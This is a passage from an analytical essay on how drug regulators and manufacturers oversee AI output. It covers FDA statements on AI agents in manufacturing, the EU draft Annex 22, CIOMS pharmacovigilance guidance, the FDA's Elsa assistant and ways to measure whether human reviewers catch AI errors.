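That demand applied to one company with a poor record, but Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, soon put it in general terms. In a statement quoted in the National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (May 2026), he said that an "expert human representative" of the quality unit must clear an AI agent's output before the company acts on it. The FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a GMP violation. The word "expert" matters after Purolea, because someone can have the authority to sign without knowing enough to notice a missing requirement.

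The article in the National Law Review objects that the FDA hasn't explained how much review is enough. Validating an AI tool, which means testing it and documenting that it works for its intended use, costs money that a company can partly recover if a reliable tool needs less checking. If the quality unit must review everything equally closely anyway, the company loses that saving and has less reason to validate. Quality staff also have little reason to reduce their reviews if the FDA may blame them for any errors they miss.

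This is right about costs, but validation still improves safety at a company that reviews everything. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors a year and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, so 20 get through. If validation leads to improvements that cut the tool's errors to ten, only two get through.

The burden of this demand depends on what counts as an output. A specification may govern every batch for years, so an hour spent reviewing it adds little work, and the quality unit already has to approve it. A camera that inspects tablets might make 100,000 decisions an hour, and a person who had to approve each one would be doing the inspection by hand. Another US rule, 21 CFR 211.68, already bases the amount of checking for computer systems in drug factories on the system's complexity and reliability.

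The FDA should therefore require individual review of AI-written procedures and compliance advice, and let validation determine how routine classifications are reviewed. Its wording about Purolea is consistent with this distinction, since the company's AI agents wrote documents and gave advice. But the agency has not made the distinction explicit, and a cautious quality manager may assume that "any output" includes routine classifications.

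The National Law Review suggests that the FDA could also assess AI tools itself through a voluntary programme, as it already does for some tools used in drug development. Manufacturers would then not each have to validate the same product from scratch. They would still be responsible for using the tool, but could sue a supplier that misrepresented what it could do.

### People in the draft Annex 22

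The EU's draft rules for AI in medicine factories, *Annex 22*, would let the amount of human review vary with how well the manufacturer has tested the model. The draft supplements the existing annex on computerised systems. The European Commission consulted on it from July to October 2025, together with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspectorates that includes the UK's MHRA.

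It covers critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Manufacturers could use only static, deterministic models in these applications. A static model doesn't learn during use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. A camera that inspects tablets could meet both conditions. A deterministic model can still be wrong, but it repeats its mistakes, which makes them easier to find by testing.

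LLMs and other generative AI "should not be used" in critical applications. Manufacturers could use them for other work if qualified staff took responsibility for making sure the output suited its purpose.

The draft gives people these duties:

| Clause | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Process experts, quality assurance, data scientists, IT staff and consultants | Cooperate closely, with adequate qualifications and defined responsibilities |
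| 2.2 | Manufacturer | Review the model's documentation even if a supplier trained and tested it |
| 3.1 | Expert in the manufacturing process | Answer for the description of the model's task, its expected data and its limitations |
| 3.3 | Manufacturer | If it has reduced testing because an operator decides, define the operator's responsibility and monitor their performance |
| 4.2 | Expert in the manufacturing process | Define the pass mark before testing begins |
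| 6.5 | Staff who have had access to the test data | Stay out of training the same model, or work on it only alongside a colleague who has not seen the data |
| 8.2 | People approving the test results | Check that the model relied on relevant features |
| 10.5 | Manufacturer | If it has reduced testing because an operator decides, keep records of the human review |

Clause 4.3 also requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If a camera replaces human inspectors, the manufacturer must know what share of defects the inspectors catch. According to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating. In comments on the draft, ISPE (2025), a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, pointed out that a direct comparison may be impossible if the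 AI changes the process. That is a fair reason for exceptions, but the general rule is valuable because nobody can tell whether the AI is an improvement without a baseline.

The confidence thresholds in clause 9.2 help determine which cases are sent to a person. If a model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it mark the case "undecided". The camera could then send a doubtful tablet to an inspector instead of classifying it. A threshold would not have helped in the first Michigan trial, where the AI approved the wrong drug with high confidence.

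### Less testing in exchange for more review

The draft's main trade-off, set out in clauses 3.3 and 10.5, is that the manufacturer may test the model less if an operator makes the final decision, but must then monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk and the amount of testing, the operator may have to review every output.

Whether this exchange is safe depends on how many errors the operator catches. Suppose thorough testing shows that one model misclassifies one case in 200, while a second model, which the company has barely tested, misclassifies one in 50. The operator would have to catch three-quarters of the second model's errors to match the first model working without review. The company wouldn't know this, because it hadn't measured the second model's error rate.

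Some errors are also invisible to someone who reviews one output at a time. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations (departures from approved procedures or conditions). Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. A periodic review then showed that the tool had never rated any deviation from one particular site as high-risk.

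The client had trained the model at a factory for sterile products and then used it at a packaging site. When the model didn't find words from its training data, such as "sterile", it gave a low or medium rating, and some of those deviations should have been rated high-risk. A deterministic model would have repeated this mistake every time. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. Bhandari gives no figures and doesn't report whether any faulty batch reached patients, but the explanation is plausible.

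Suppose a Qualified Person had certified a batch from that site after reading that the batch's only deviation was low-risk. They would have to explain the certification, but they would have had little reason to doubt a rating the quality team had already approved. The company would bear more responsibility, because it moved the tool to a new site without checking that it worked there. The quality team's responsibility would depend on whether anyone had told them where the model was trained.

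ISPE objected that clause 10.5 was too prescriptive and that reviewing every output could discourage manufacturers from using machine learning. It preferred automated monitoring that refers only anomalies to an expert. The two positions are closer than the objection suggests, because under the clause reduced testing "may imply" review of every output, and ISPE's proposed replacement also bases the amount of review on risk and testing.

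The larger difference is between the draft and the FDA's position. Under the draft, a manufacturer could test a model thoroughly and then review only part of its output. If Davis's statement applies to that model, such partial review could be a violation in the US.

### The dispute over generative AI

EMA (2026) reported in February that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments. Paris (2026) wrote in *European GMP Regulations* that one of the main themes was that the annex should not ban particular technologies, such as LLMs, outright. ISPE argued that manufacturers should be able to use generative AI even in critical applications if they evaluate it rigorously and justify the risk. It also criticised the draft for dividing uses into critical and non-critical, because risk comes in degrees and the draft does not define "direct impact".

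There are good reasons for the ban. Drapeau explains why four of the draft's controls fit LLMs badly:

- The manufacturer must keep test data separate from training data, but it usually can't inspect what a supplier trained an LLM on.
- An LLM can write a convincing explanation of its answer that doesn't reflect how it produced the answer.
- The probability that an LLM assigns to its next word does not measure whether the statement is true.
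- A supplier can change a model on its own servers without the manufacturer noticing.

Drapeau nevertheless doubts that a ban is the answer, because drug factories already depend on people, who also give different answers on different days. Manufacturers manage this by training them, testing them on particular tasks and monitoring their work. Drapeau proposes testing the reviewer and the AI together, so that a person would qualify to use one version of one system for one task. The test would be done under realistic time pressure and include specific faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact.

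This is more convincing than a general AI course, because it tests whether the reviewer can find errors. It could also be expensive, because a manufacturer whose supplier updates its model every month might have to reassess its reviewers just as often. As Drapeau admits, even a reviewer who does well in the test may be unable to see some failures in a finished document.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is considering whether to judge AI models by their impact and how manufacturers control the risks, instead of by whether they are deterministic. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's inspectors' working group, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafting group would decide.

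The agency held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), the agency asked how reliably guardrails (controls that block or flag bad output) can contain errors such as fabricated data, what human review manufacturers would still need, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to AI regardless of the safeguards.

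In the EU, only a Qualified Person can certify a batch, so AI cannot. It is harder to decide whether to allow AI in the tasks that inform certification, such as rating deviations or summarising the batch record. An LLM that left a serious deviation out of the summary could influence the certification without making any decision itself.

EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry associations to lead all six topics on the open day, including human oversight. These speakers know factories well, but their associations' members also want permission to use AI. The drafting group should give most weight to measured error rates, which EMA requested.

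In February the agency expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027. The annex was still a draft on 4 November, so manufacturers don't yet know whether the final version will keep the ban on generative AI. Existing manufacturing rules apply in the meantime. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) argues that these are flexible enough to cover AI, which a company must justify and defend like any other manufacturing control.

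### AI in safety reports

Unlike factories, drug safety departments don't control what they receive. An individual case safety report may begin as a nurse's letter, a patient's phone call or a journal article. To be valid, it needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. Staff then enter the details, code the reaction, look for duplicates, judge how serious the reaction is and assess whether the medicine caused it.

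In the EU, the company must also submit serious cases within 15 days and non-serious ones within 90. If software rated the Lisbon patient's jaundice as non-serious, the report could wait for weeks in the wrong queue. The company would answer for the delay, even if a supplier had built the software.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) wrote the most detailed international guidance on such tools, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), with experts from regulators, companies and universities. According to CIOMS's slides, *AI in pharmacovigilance*, 46 organisations submitted more than 1,000 comments on the draft. The report has no legal force, but the European Medicines Agency regards it as an important foundation for future guidance.

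The table takes six of the report's eight use cases and adds, for illustration, an error that a reviewer could easily miss in each.

| Use case in the CIOMS report | Possible error |
|---|---|
| An LLM extracts data from a report | It leaves out another medicine the patient was taking |
| Software finds duplicate cases | It merges two patients into one |
| An AI assistant translates a report | It turns "no fever" into "fever" |
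| A model helps assess whether the medicine caused the reaction | It gives a plausible answer based on an incomplete history |
| A tool dismisses false signals, meaning apparent new risks that aren't real | It dismisses a real one |
| Generative AI summarises a large collection of safety documents | It overlooks the one document that disagrees |

A reviewer who has the original letter can correct a bad translation, but may never see a wrongly merged case or a dismissed signal.

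The CIOMS report's chapter on human oversight covers how people should be involved and how their traditional roles will change. RAPS's *International group proposes best practices for AI* quotes what appears to be the consultation version, which states that the extent and nature of oversight should be "risk-based, incorporating quality assurance principles". A company following this approach might have a person approve every causality assessment for a fatal case, but check only some translations of reports about mild headaches. It would also need to check some of the signals its AI tool had dismissed.

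In the version of CIOMS's definitions that RAPS quotes, a human in the loop makes a decision together with the machine. With a human on the loop, the machine decides or produces a result by itself and a person checks it. The second definition doesn't specify whether the check comes before or after the result takes effect. A company should specify this in its procedures for serious cases with a 15-day deadline, because a late correction may not undo the delay.

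CIOMS also uses the term "human in command", which the EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines define as the ability to oversee an AI system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it. The qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance should have this ability. In a large company, that person can't read every case, but they can ask for error rates and insist on changes. If the IT department can introduce a new model without telling them, they lack this control but are still responsible for the system.

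According to RAPS, the consultation version also predicted that companies would rely less on teams of pharmacovigilance professionals as AI took over some of their tasks. Before a company cuts staff because of AI, it should work out how many people it needs to investigate the cases the software gets wrong. Otherwise the responsible person loses the colleagues they need to fulfil a duty they still hold.

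The EU is preparing its own guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance as a set of questions and answers, a format that lets regulators add new cases as they gain experience. EMA (2026) expects to consult on a draft in spring 2027. It surveyed regulators and companies in May 2026 on what the guidance should cover, and in early results they considered human oversight the most critical topic. Companies also want to know what inspectors will expect of them.

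Companies may not get precise answers. At the February meeting, regulators warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context, and said that sponsors and applicants are ultimately responsible for compliance. Leaving the choice of tool to companies is reasonable, but they need a clear answer on whether a person must read every serious case. If each company decides for itself, the most cautious will bear costs that their competitors avoid.

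### The EMA and FDA principles

In January 2026 the two agencies jointly published ten principles of good AI practice in drug development. According to Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, a Polish legal commentary, the principles are not binding and cover the whole life of a medicine, from research to safety monitoring. Under the first, "human-centric by design", companies should develop and use AI in line with ethical values. The commentary interprets the first three principles together as keeping AI under human control within defined management processes.

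The FDA's announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, also lists multidisciplinary expertise and risk-based performance assessment. Multidisciplinary expertise could have helped Bhandari's client, because someone who knew both the packaging site and the training data might have seen the problem before the tool went live. Performance assessment would be most useful if companies assessed the reviewer and the model together.

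None of the ten headings names a role such as the quality unit or the Qualified Person. The principles add little on who answers for an error, so companies still have to look to the older laws. The agencies' shared glossary of about 50 AI terms, which they expected to publish in the last quarter of 2026, may be more useful in practice. In the draft Annex 22, a person who makes a decision using a model's output is "in the loop". Under the CIOMS definition that RAPS quotes, a person who checks a result the machine has produced by itself is "on the loop". A company could use either label for a medical reviewer who approves an AI-written case assessment, so an inspector would have to ask what the reviewer does.

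## How medicines regulators oversee their own use of AI

Regulators that require manufacturers to check AI output now use LLMs to help examine those manufacturers' applications. An inspector may find out if a manufacturer skips its checks, but no inspector visits the regulator. Outsiders therefore have to judge how well the regulator oversees its own use of AI from what it publishes and from what courts, auditors and legislators can get it to reveal.

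### What an assessor does with an application

In the EU, teams from national agencies divide an application for the MASH tablet by subject, such as manufacturing quality, animal studies and clinical trials. An assessor reads the company's summary, opens the underlying study reports where a result matters or looks odd, and writes a judgement of the evidence. The committee then sends the company a list of questions, and the assessors review its answers. FDA reviewers do much the same, but they routinely receive data on individual patients and can rerun the company's analyses, whereas EU assessors have mostly worked from the company's tables.

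FDA officials said in May 2026 that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, submissions and the regulatory history, as Turow reports. AI could shorten four parts of an assessor's work:

- Finding precedents, such as how the agency treated a similar liver risk in another drug. The assessor can check the precedents the tool finds, but not the ones it misses.
- Summarising study reports. Here too, the main danger is an omission.
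- Comparing documents, such as two versions of a leaflet. This is the easiest output to check, because the assessor has both texts.
- Drafting questions to the company. An unnecessary question costs time, but if the draft leaves out an important one, the company may never have to answer it.

Weighing the evidence is harder to delegate to AI. Steven Musser, an FDA food research official, warned at the same conference that an AI tool might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without assessing which studies were better.

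### A liver finding, from table to report

Suppose a trial gave the MASH tablet to 600 people and a placebo to 300. A table in the study report shows a severe rise in a liver enzyme in 12 people on the tablet (2 per cent) and three on placebo (1 per cent). According to a footnote, the table excludes rises found after people stopped treatment. A separate listing contains six of these, all in the tablet group. Including them raises the tablet's rate to 3 per cent and doubles the excess risk, from one in 100 people to two in 100.

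An LLM summarises the result as "2 per cent against 1 per cent" and links to the correct table, but drops the footnote.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Company prepares the table | It excludes late cases | A reviewer who reruns the analysis from patient data |
| LLM summarises the table | It drops the footnote | The assessor, by reading the whole table |
| Assessor drafts the report | They copy the 2 per cent and call the risk acceptable | A second assessor who opens the table |
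| Committee discusses the report | Members weigh the wrong figure | A member who asks about late cases |
| Company reads the report | It leaves the error uncorrected | The company, which has all the figures |
| Agency approves the product information | It understates the risk to doctors | Pharmacovigilance staff, once patients have had reactions |

The first assessor has the best chance of catching the error, because most later readers see the report and not the table. The link to the source doesn't help much, because an assessor who follows it will find "12 of 600" and may check no further.

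The company is an unreliable safeguard because it has much less reason to correct an error that makes its medicine look safer than one that makes it look more dangerous. It would have objected immediately if the summary had given the rate as 20 per cent. Agencies should therefore concentrate their checks on reassuring statements about safety, which the company is least likely to dispute.

A human assessor could also overlook the footnote. But an LLM that tends to drop footnotes could do so in many applications at once, and the people checking its summaries might never compare what they find.

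### Elsa and the invented studies

The FDA launched Elsa, an LLM-based assistant for its staff, on 2 June 2025. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that some employees found it accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers.

Later that month the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" because it has to cite documents. Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025) reports that he then limited the claim to when staff used Elsa with a document library and forced citations, and that without a library it could hallucinate like any other LLM. Even the narrower claim goes too far, because a forced citation makes it harder to invent a source, but Elsa could still misdescribe a real one or, as with the liver table, leave out the part that matters.

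In July, CNN reported the experiences of six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo, three had found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes, and three said it made up studies. One employee told CNN that anything staff lacked time to double-check was unreliable, adding, "It hallucinates confidently." Elsa also couldn't open many of the documents reviewers needed (NBC Palm Springs, 2025). Employees said it couldn't answer how many times a company had applied for approval, according to Futurism.

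Three anonymous accounts show that some staff caught invented studies in Elsa's output, which suggests that human review was working at least some of the time. These accounts are not enough to establish how often Elsa invented studies, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports that Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, replied that he hadn't heard those specific concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. Walsh conceded that Elsa, like many other LLMs, could hallucinate. Makary also told CNN that most staff used it for organisational work, such as finding studies and summarising meetings. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* contrasts this with his earlier statements that Elsa would revolutionise how the US approves drugs.

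AI use at the FDA grew quickly, although officials' figures measure different things. In December 2025 the FDA said that more than 70 per cent of staff used Elsa voluntarily. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* reports that Walsh later put the use of any generative AI, not only Elsa, at more than 80 per cent, up from about 1 per cent in early 2025. In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that over 90 per cent of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to speed up approvals. None of these figures shows how many reviewers use AI only for minor tasks, such as tidying up meeting notes, and how many rely on it to summarise safety tables.

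### Version 4.0 and the claim that experts verify everything

On 6 May 2026, FDA (2026) announced Elsa 4.0 and a data platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). HALO combines more than 40 systems that held applications and other submissions. Elsa 4.0 can search large document collections, analyse data, draw charts, generate documents and run custom agents. As the agency connects Elsa to HALO, staff will no longer have to upload documents into each chat.

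Letting Elsa search HALO addresses the complaint that it couldn't reach the documents reviewers needed, but also makes its work harder to check. Reviewers who uploaded study reports themselves knew what Elsa was working from, whereas in a HALO search the software selects the material. Athni warns that a retrieval error could spread through the review process instead of staying in a single query. The FDA has also moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, so what staff learned about Claude's mistakes may not apply to Gemini.

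The agency says human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation", which is hard to believe if taken literally. To verify all the inputs, a reviewer would have to know which relevant documents the search had left out. Nobody can check an LLM's processing step by step the way a statistician can recalculate the figures in a chart. The claim about outputs is more plausible, because reviewers sign their reviews and colleagues read them.

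The FDA has disclosed several ways it could check Elsa's work. In 2025 Walsh described training, pop-up reminders to verify answers and several layers of human review. According to Turow, officials have since described REN Bench, an automated system for testing LLM output against the FDA's own datasets, and a method of connecting models to data that leaves an audit trail. National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) reports that the FDA has also set up two councils to oversee its use of AI, one for internal operations and one for external policy.

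These arrangements are useful, but the announcement of Elsa 4.0 does not include an error rate, the share of outputs that staff trace to their sources or the number of mistakes they have caught. Turow's account also omits results from REN Bench, though it reports 98 per cent accuracy on a different task, removing confidential information from documents before release. The FDA could publish a similar figure for summaries of safety data. Until it does, its claim describes only what staff are supposed to do.

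FDA officials had also said publicly that the agency does not use AI for enforcement or external communications, but at the May conference officials acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters and other letters about promotional material.

HALO also raises a confidentiality problem. Turow explains that the FDA is not allowed to use one company's application to inform its review of another's. If Elsa searched both, a reviewer could receive an answer shaped by a competitor's trade secrets without realising it. The FDA says it doesn't train Elsa on companies' data and that it separates data by centre. Neither measure would necessarily keep two applications within the drug centre apart, so companies also depend on access controls and on reviewers tracing each answer to its source.

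In December 2025 the FDA listed "review validation" among the tasks that AI agents would support. If Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant, drafts a summary and an agent built on the same model validates it, both could miss the same footnote in a source table. The agent would be a useful extra check, but a human colleague would still need to compare the summary with the table.

### Fewer staff and new leaders

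Checking AI output takes staff time, and the FDA's workforce had shrunk by 4,550 by April 2026, according to the health department figure in IBTimes UK's *Trump's FDA Pick Heidi Overton Collapses Before Senate Vote*. Los Angeles Times' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026) puts the loss at about 20 per cent. The FDA's new hires are equal to 39 per cent of the number it laid off, according to a union count reported in The Pulse of NH's *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts*. In November the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs and was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

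As a rough illustration, suppose a review task used to take ten hours, five of them spent gathering information. With a fifth fewer staff and the same number of applications, reviewers must now finish it in eight. If Elsa halves the gathering time, the task takes seven and a half hours, which leaves half an hour to check everything Elsa found and wrote. If Elsa cuts the gathering to one hour, the reviewer has two hours for checking. The 20 per cent loss covers the whole agency, so drug reviewers may be under more or less pressure than in this example.

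AI could make up for the lost staff only if it saves a lot of time and needs little checking. One employee told CNN in 2025 that having to be extra vigilant with Elsa wasted time. Elsa has improved since then, but managers who count the hours it saves should also count the hours staff spend checking its output.

The leaders who introduced Elsa have gone. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, also left. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quoted Tala Fakhouri, an AI and regulatory strategy executive, as saying it was unclear who was in charge of the FDA's agency-wide AI work.

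The FDA partly answered this question in September, when it made Jared Seehafer its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*. It also confirmed Michael Davis as permanent head of the drug centre. Davis told manufacturers that an expert must clear an AI agent's output, so he is well placed to apply the same rule to his own reviewers.

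The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination in November, and at the end of the month Kennedy named Sara Brenner acting commissioner. BioSpace's *Sara Brenner to lead FDA again as Diamantas prepares to step down* reports that her predecessor, Kyle Diamantas, was to leave on 4 December. Diamantas had called AI a top priority, but the FDA's AI policy could change again under Brenner or a permanent commissioner.

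At the May conference, officials described their approach as "human in the lead". They said AI was not making regulatory decisions, but they would not rule this out for the future, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. In November the agency described AI's role in reviews as "assistive".

### The EU network's tools

The European Medicines Agency and the heads of the national agencies issued principles for staff who use LLMs in September 2024. Under the principles, staff should be careful about what data they enter, think critically about the output and cross-check it, keep learning, and know whom to consult about problems. Agencies should set rules for safe use, train their staff and share experience. The advice is sound, but it doesn't specify how much of a 20-page summary an assessor should trace to its sources.

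The network's tools mostly search for information, support office work or automate processes. EU regulators have had a search tool called Scientific Explorer since March 2024. It first covered the scientific advice that the European Medicines Agency had given to companies, and in 2025 the agency added information on initial marketing applications for human medicines. An assessor could use it to see how colleagues handled late liver cases in another trial.

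One way to test such a tool is to compare its results with a database compiled by hand. If the database held 100 relevant precedents and the tool found 90 of them, the assessor would know that it misses about one in ten. The European Medicines Agency describes the tool in its Observatory report but gives no such figure.

Sweden's medicines agency offers other EU regulators a set of AI applications called AI@MPA, which helps assessors search product information and find relevant guidelines and earlier assessment reports. In 2025 it added three tools that need very different amounts of expertise to check:

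- PACKSIM looks for medicine packs that resemble each other. An assessor can put the two packs side by side.
- REGULUS processes documents and answers regulatory questions. An assessor has to trace each answer to the rule or guideline behind it.
- SCHEMA maps chemical structures so that assessors can apply safety data from known molecules to a new one. Only someone with the right scientific training can judge whether two molecules are similar enough for that.

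The network also adopted a shared catalogue of AI tools in 2025. Agencies can reuse another agency's tool instead of building their own, and if the Swedish agency finds a fault in REGULUS, it knows which other agencies to warn. But sharing also spreads faults. If assessors in ten countries use a search tool that misses a relevant precedent, they could all agree on the same wrong conclusion.

Workshops with the national agencies collected 61 use cases in four groups: drafting and summarising, validation and quality assurance, finding information, and a mixed group. The network will support the first two with shared prompts and plans a set of AI assistants for finding information. Other uses of its tools include screening the literature for side effects, sorting safety reports and identifying commercially confidential information.

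The European Medicines Agency says that AI tools for regulatory assessment need further investment, including in ways to validate models, evaluate their explanations and audit them. It says the same of testing and continuously monitoring AI. This admission is more informative than the FDA's claim that experts verify everything, but the gaps mean that the network is introducing tools before it has settled how to audit them.

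Regulators elsewhere are also experimenting with AI. Members of the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities have discussed a chatbot as the first point of contact for clinical trial applications and an AI-assisted tool for assessing the quality of generic medicines. At their summit in October 2025, they recognised a need for globally agreed principles on the ethical use of AI in medicines regulation.

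### Who answers for the decision

An assessor who copies a wrong figure from an AI summary is accountable to their own agency for careless work. The company that applied for approval takes any dispute to the institution that made the decision. In the EU, the scientific committee is responsible for its opinion and the European Commission for the legally binding decision, which the company can challenge in the EU's General Court. In the US, the official who signs the approval or refusal does so on behalf of the FDA.

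Medicines regulators already have arrangements for officials who rely on advice. In November 2026, for example, the FDA's biologics centre set up a safety council of senior experts. According to Akin's *FDA Creates CBER Safety Council, Creating Separate Postmarket Safety Review* (2026), the council may recommend action, but the centre's director "remains responsible". The director should likewise remain responsible when relying on an AI summary.

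Patients harmed by a medicine rarely get compensation from the regulator that approved it. US law generally protects federal agencies from claims over discretionary decisions, and EU institutions pay only for sufficiently serious breaches of the law. This makes it more important for patients that somebody catches mistakes before approval.

Agencies must also give reasons for their decisions. In *Artegodan* (2002), an EU court held that the committee's opinion must show a comprehensible link between the scientific findings and its conclusions. In the US, a court can overturn a decision that has no rational connection to the evidence. When the FDA refuses an application, it must send a complete response letter describing the specific deficiencies.

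An agency that justified a decision by saying "the software recommended it" would meet neither standard. An agency that uses AI can still give good reasons if a person has confirmed that they match the evidence. If the FDA refused the MASH tablet because of a study that Elsa had invented, the company could point out that the study did not exist, and it wouldn't have to prove that AI was involved.

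This protects companies better than patients. A company can challenge an error that leads to a refusal, but no applicant will challenge an approval based on an underestimated rate of liver injury. Outsiders might notice such an error if they can read the assessment. The EU publishes an assessment report for each medicine it authorises centrally, and the FDA publishes its reviews of new active ingredients, naming participating staff who agree to it. However, the FDA appears to have paused publication of complete response letters, which it issues when it refuses approval, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

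### Whether a company can find out that AI was used

A company has no general right to learn whether an assessor used AI on its application. Public registers help only a little, because they describe tools without recording their use in particular cases. US agencies publish lists of their AI uses, and the number the FDA reported rose by 148 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center study that Bilodeau cites. In the UK, central government bodies must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. This requirement should cover any MHRA tool that shapes licensing decisions.

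The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap. Its right to an explanation covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems, which don't include those used to assess medicines. The Act also requires publishers to disclose when text informing the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An agency whose assessors review an AI-drafted public report would therefore not normally have to mention the AI.

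The company could request the agency's records. EU law gives it access to its own file, within limits, and US law lets anyone request federal documents, but agencies can often withhold internal drafts and deliberations. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), American courts have also been reluctant to question officials about how they reached a decision.

Turow advises companies to examine FDA letters for signs of AI-generated reasoning and to challenge conclusions that lack good scientific evidence. Challenging such conclusions makes sense whether a person or an AI wrote them. Looking for signs of AI is less useful, because people also write inconsistent letters and a well-edited AI draft may show no signs.

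It would be better for the agency to record in the assessment report which tasks AI performed, which tool and version it used, and who checked the result against the source. The FDA says it already has an audit trail, so much of this information should exist. Agencies may fear that disclosure would lead companies to contest every refusal because AI was involved. A bare statement that staff used AI might well have that effect, and it would reveal little when most staff use it. Companies would have less to contest if the report noted that an LLM summarised the liver table and that a named assessor checked the summary against the table and its footnotes. Patients would also have more reason to trust the figure.

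## How oversight is checked in practice

To judge oversight, an employer or inspector has to find out whether a review took place, whether the reviewer was able to catch errors, and whether fewer patients came to harm. No single kind of evidence covers all three. For example, if an assessment report named the person who checked an AI summary against the table of liver data, readers would know that someone had done the check, but not whether that person usually notices a missing footnote or whether such checks prevent any harm to patients.

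| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Signature or approval log | Who accepted the output, and when | Whether they looked at the evidence |
| Log of files opened | Whether the reviewer opened the source | Whether they read or understood it |
| Time per item | Reviews too short to be real | Whether a longer review was any good |
| Override rate | The most errors reviewers can have caught, if the tool's error rate is known | Whether the overrides were right |
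| Second review of a random sample | Roughly how many errors got past the first reviewer | Errors that both reviewers miss |
| Seeded errors | What share of known errors reviewers catch | What share of real errors they catch, if those are harder |
| Incident and near-miss reports | What kinds of error occur | How often they occur |

### Whether a review took place

Most systems log who approved an output and when. In US drug factories, 21 CFR Part 11 requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. It also requires an audit trail of actions that create, change or delete a record. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* describes plans to revise Annex 11 to the EU's GMP guide to strengthen controls on audit trails and electronic signatures.

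A system can comply with Part 11 without logging which files a reviewer opened, because opening a file doesn't create or change it. In the metformin case, a log of opened files would be more useful than the signature.

The time spent on each item can show that a review did not take place. If a patient's record takes 20 seconds to load and a pharmacist approved half of the prescriptions in under ten seconds, the pharmacist did not consult the record for those. But quick checks can still be accurate, as the Michigan pharmacists took between five and nine seconds to check a vial and were usually right. A long review time may only reflect an interruption, such as a phone call.

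### Whether reviewers catch errors

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 medication reviews, of which 200 (2 per cent) are wrong, and pharmacists override 30 (0.3 per cent). Even if every override corrected a real error, the pharmacists caught only 15 per cent of the errors. If ten of the overrides were mistaken, they caught 10 per cent. By comparing the number of errors with the number of overrides, the employer can tell that at least 170 wrong reviews went through, without rereading any cases.

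A higher override rate would not prove that the pharmacists were doing well. If they overrode 2 per cent of the reviews at random, they would correct about four of the 200 errors and wrongly override 196 correct reviews. The calculation also requires the tool's error rate, and the supplier's figure may not hold for local patients.

An employer can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having an experienced pharmacist recheck a random sample of approved outputs without seeing the first reviewer's notes. Finding no errors is reassuring only if the sample is large. If a share *p* of approved outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. When the checks find no errors, 3/*n* is therefore the approximate upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the error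 rate. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks with no errors, or 100 hours at two minutes each.

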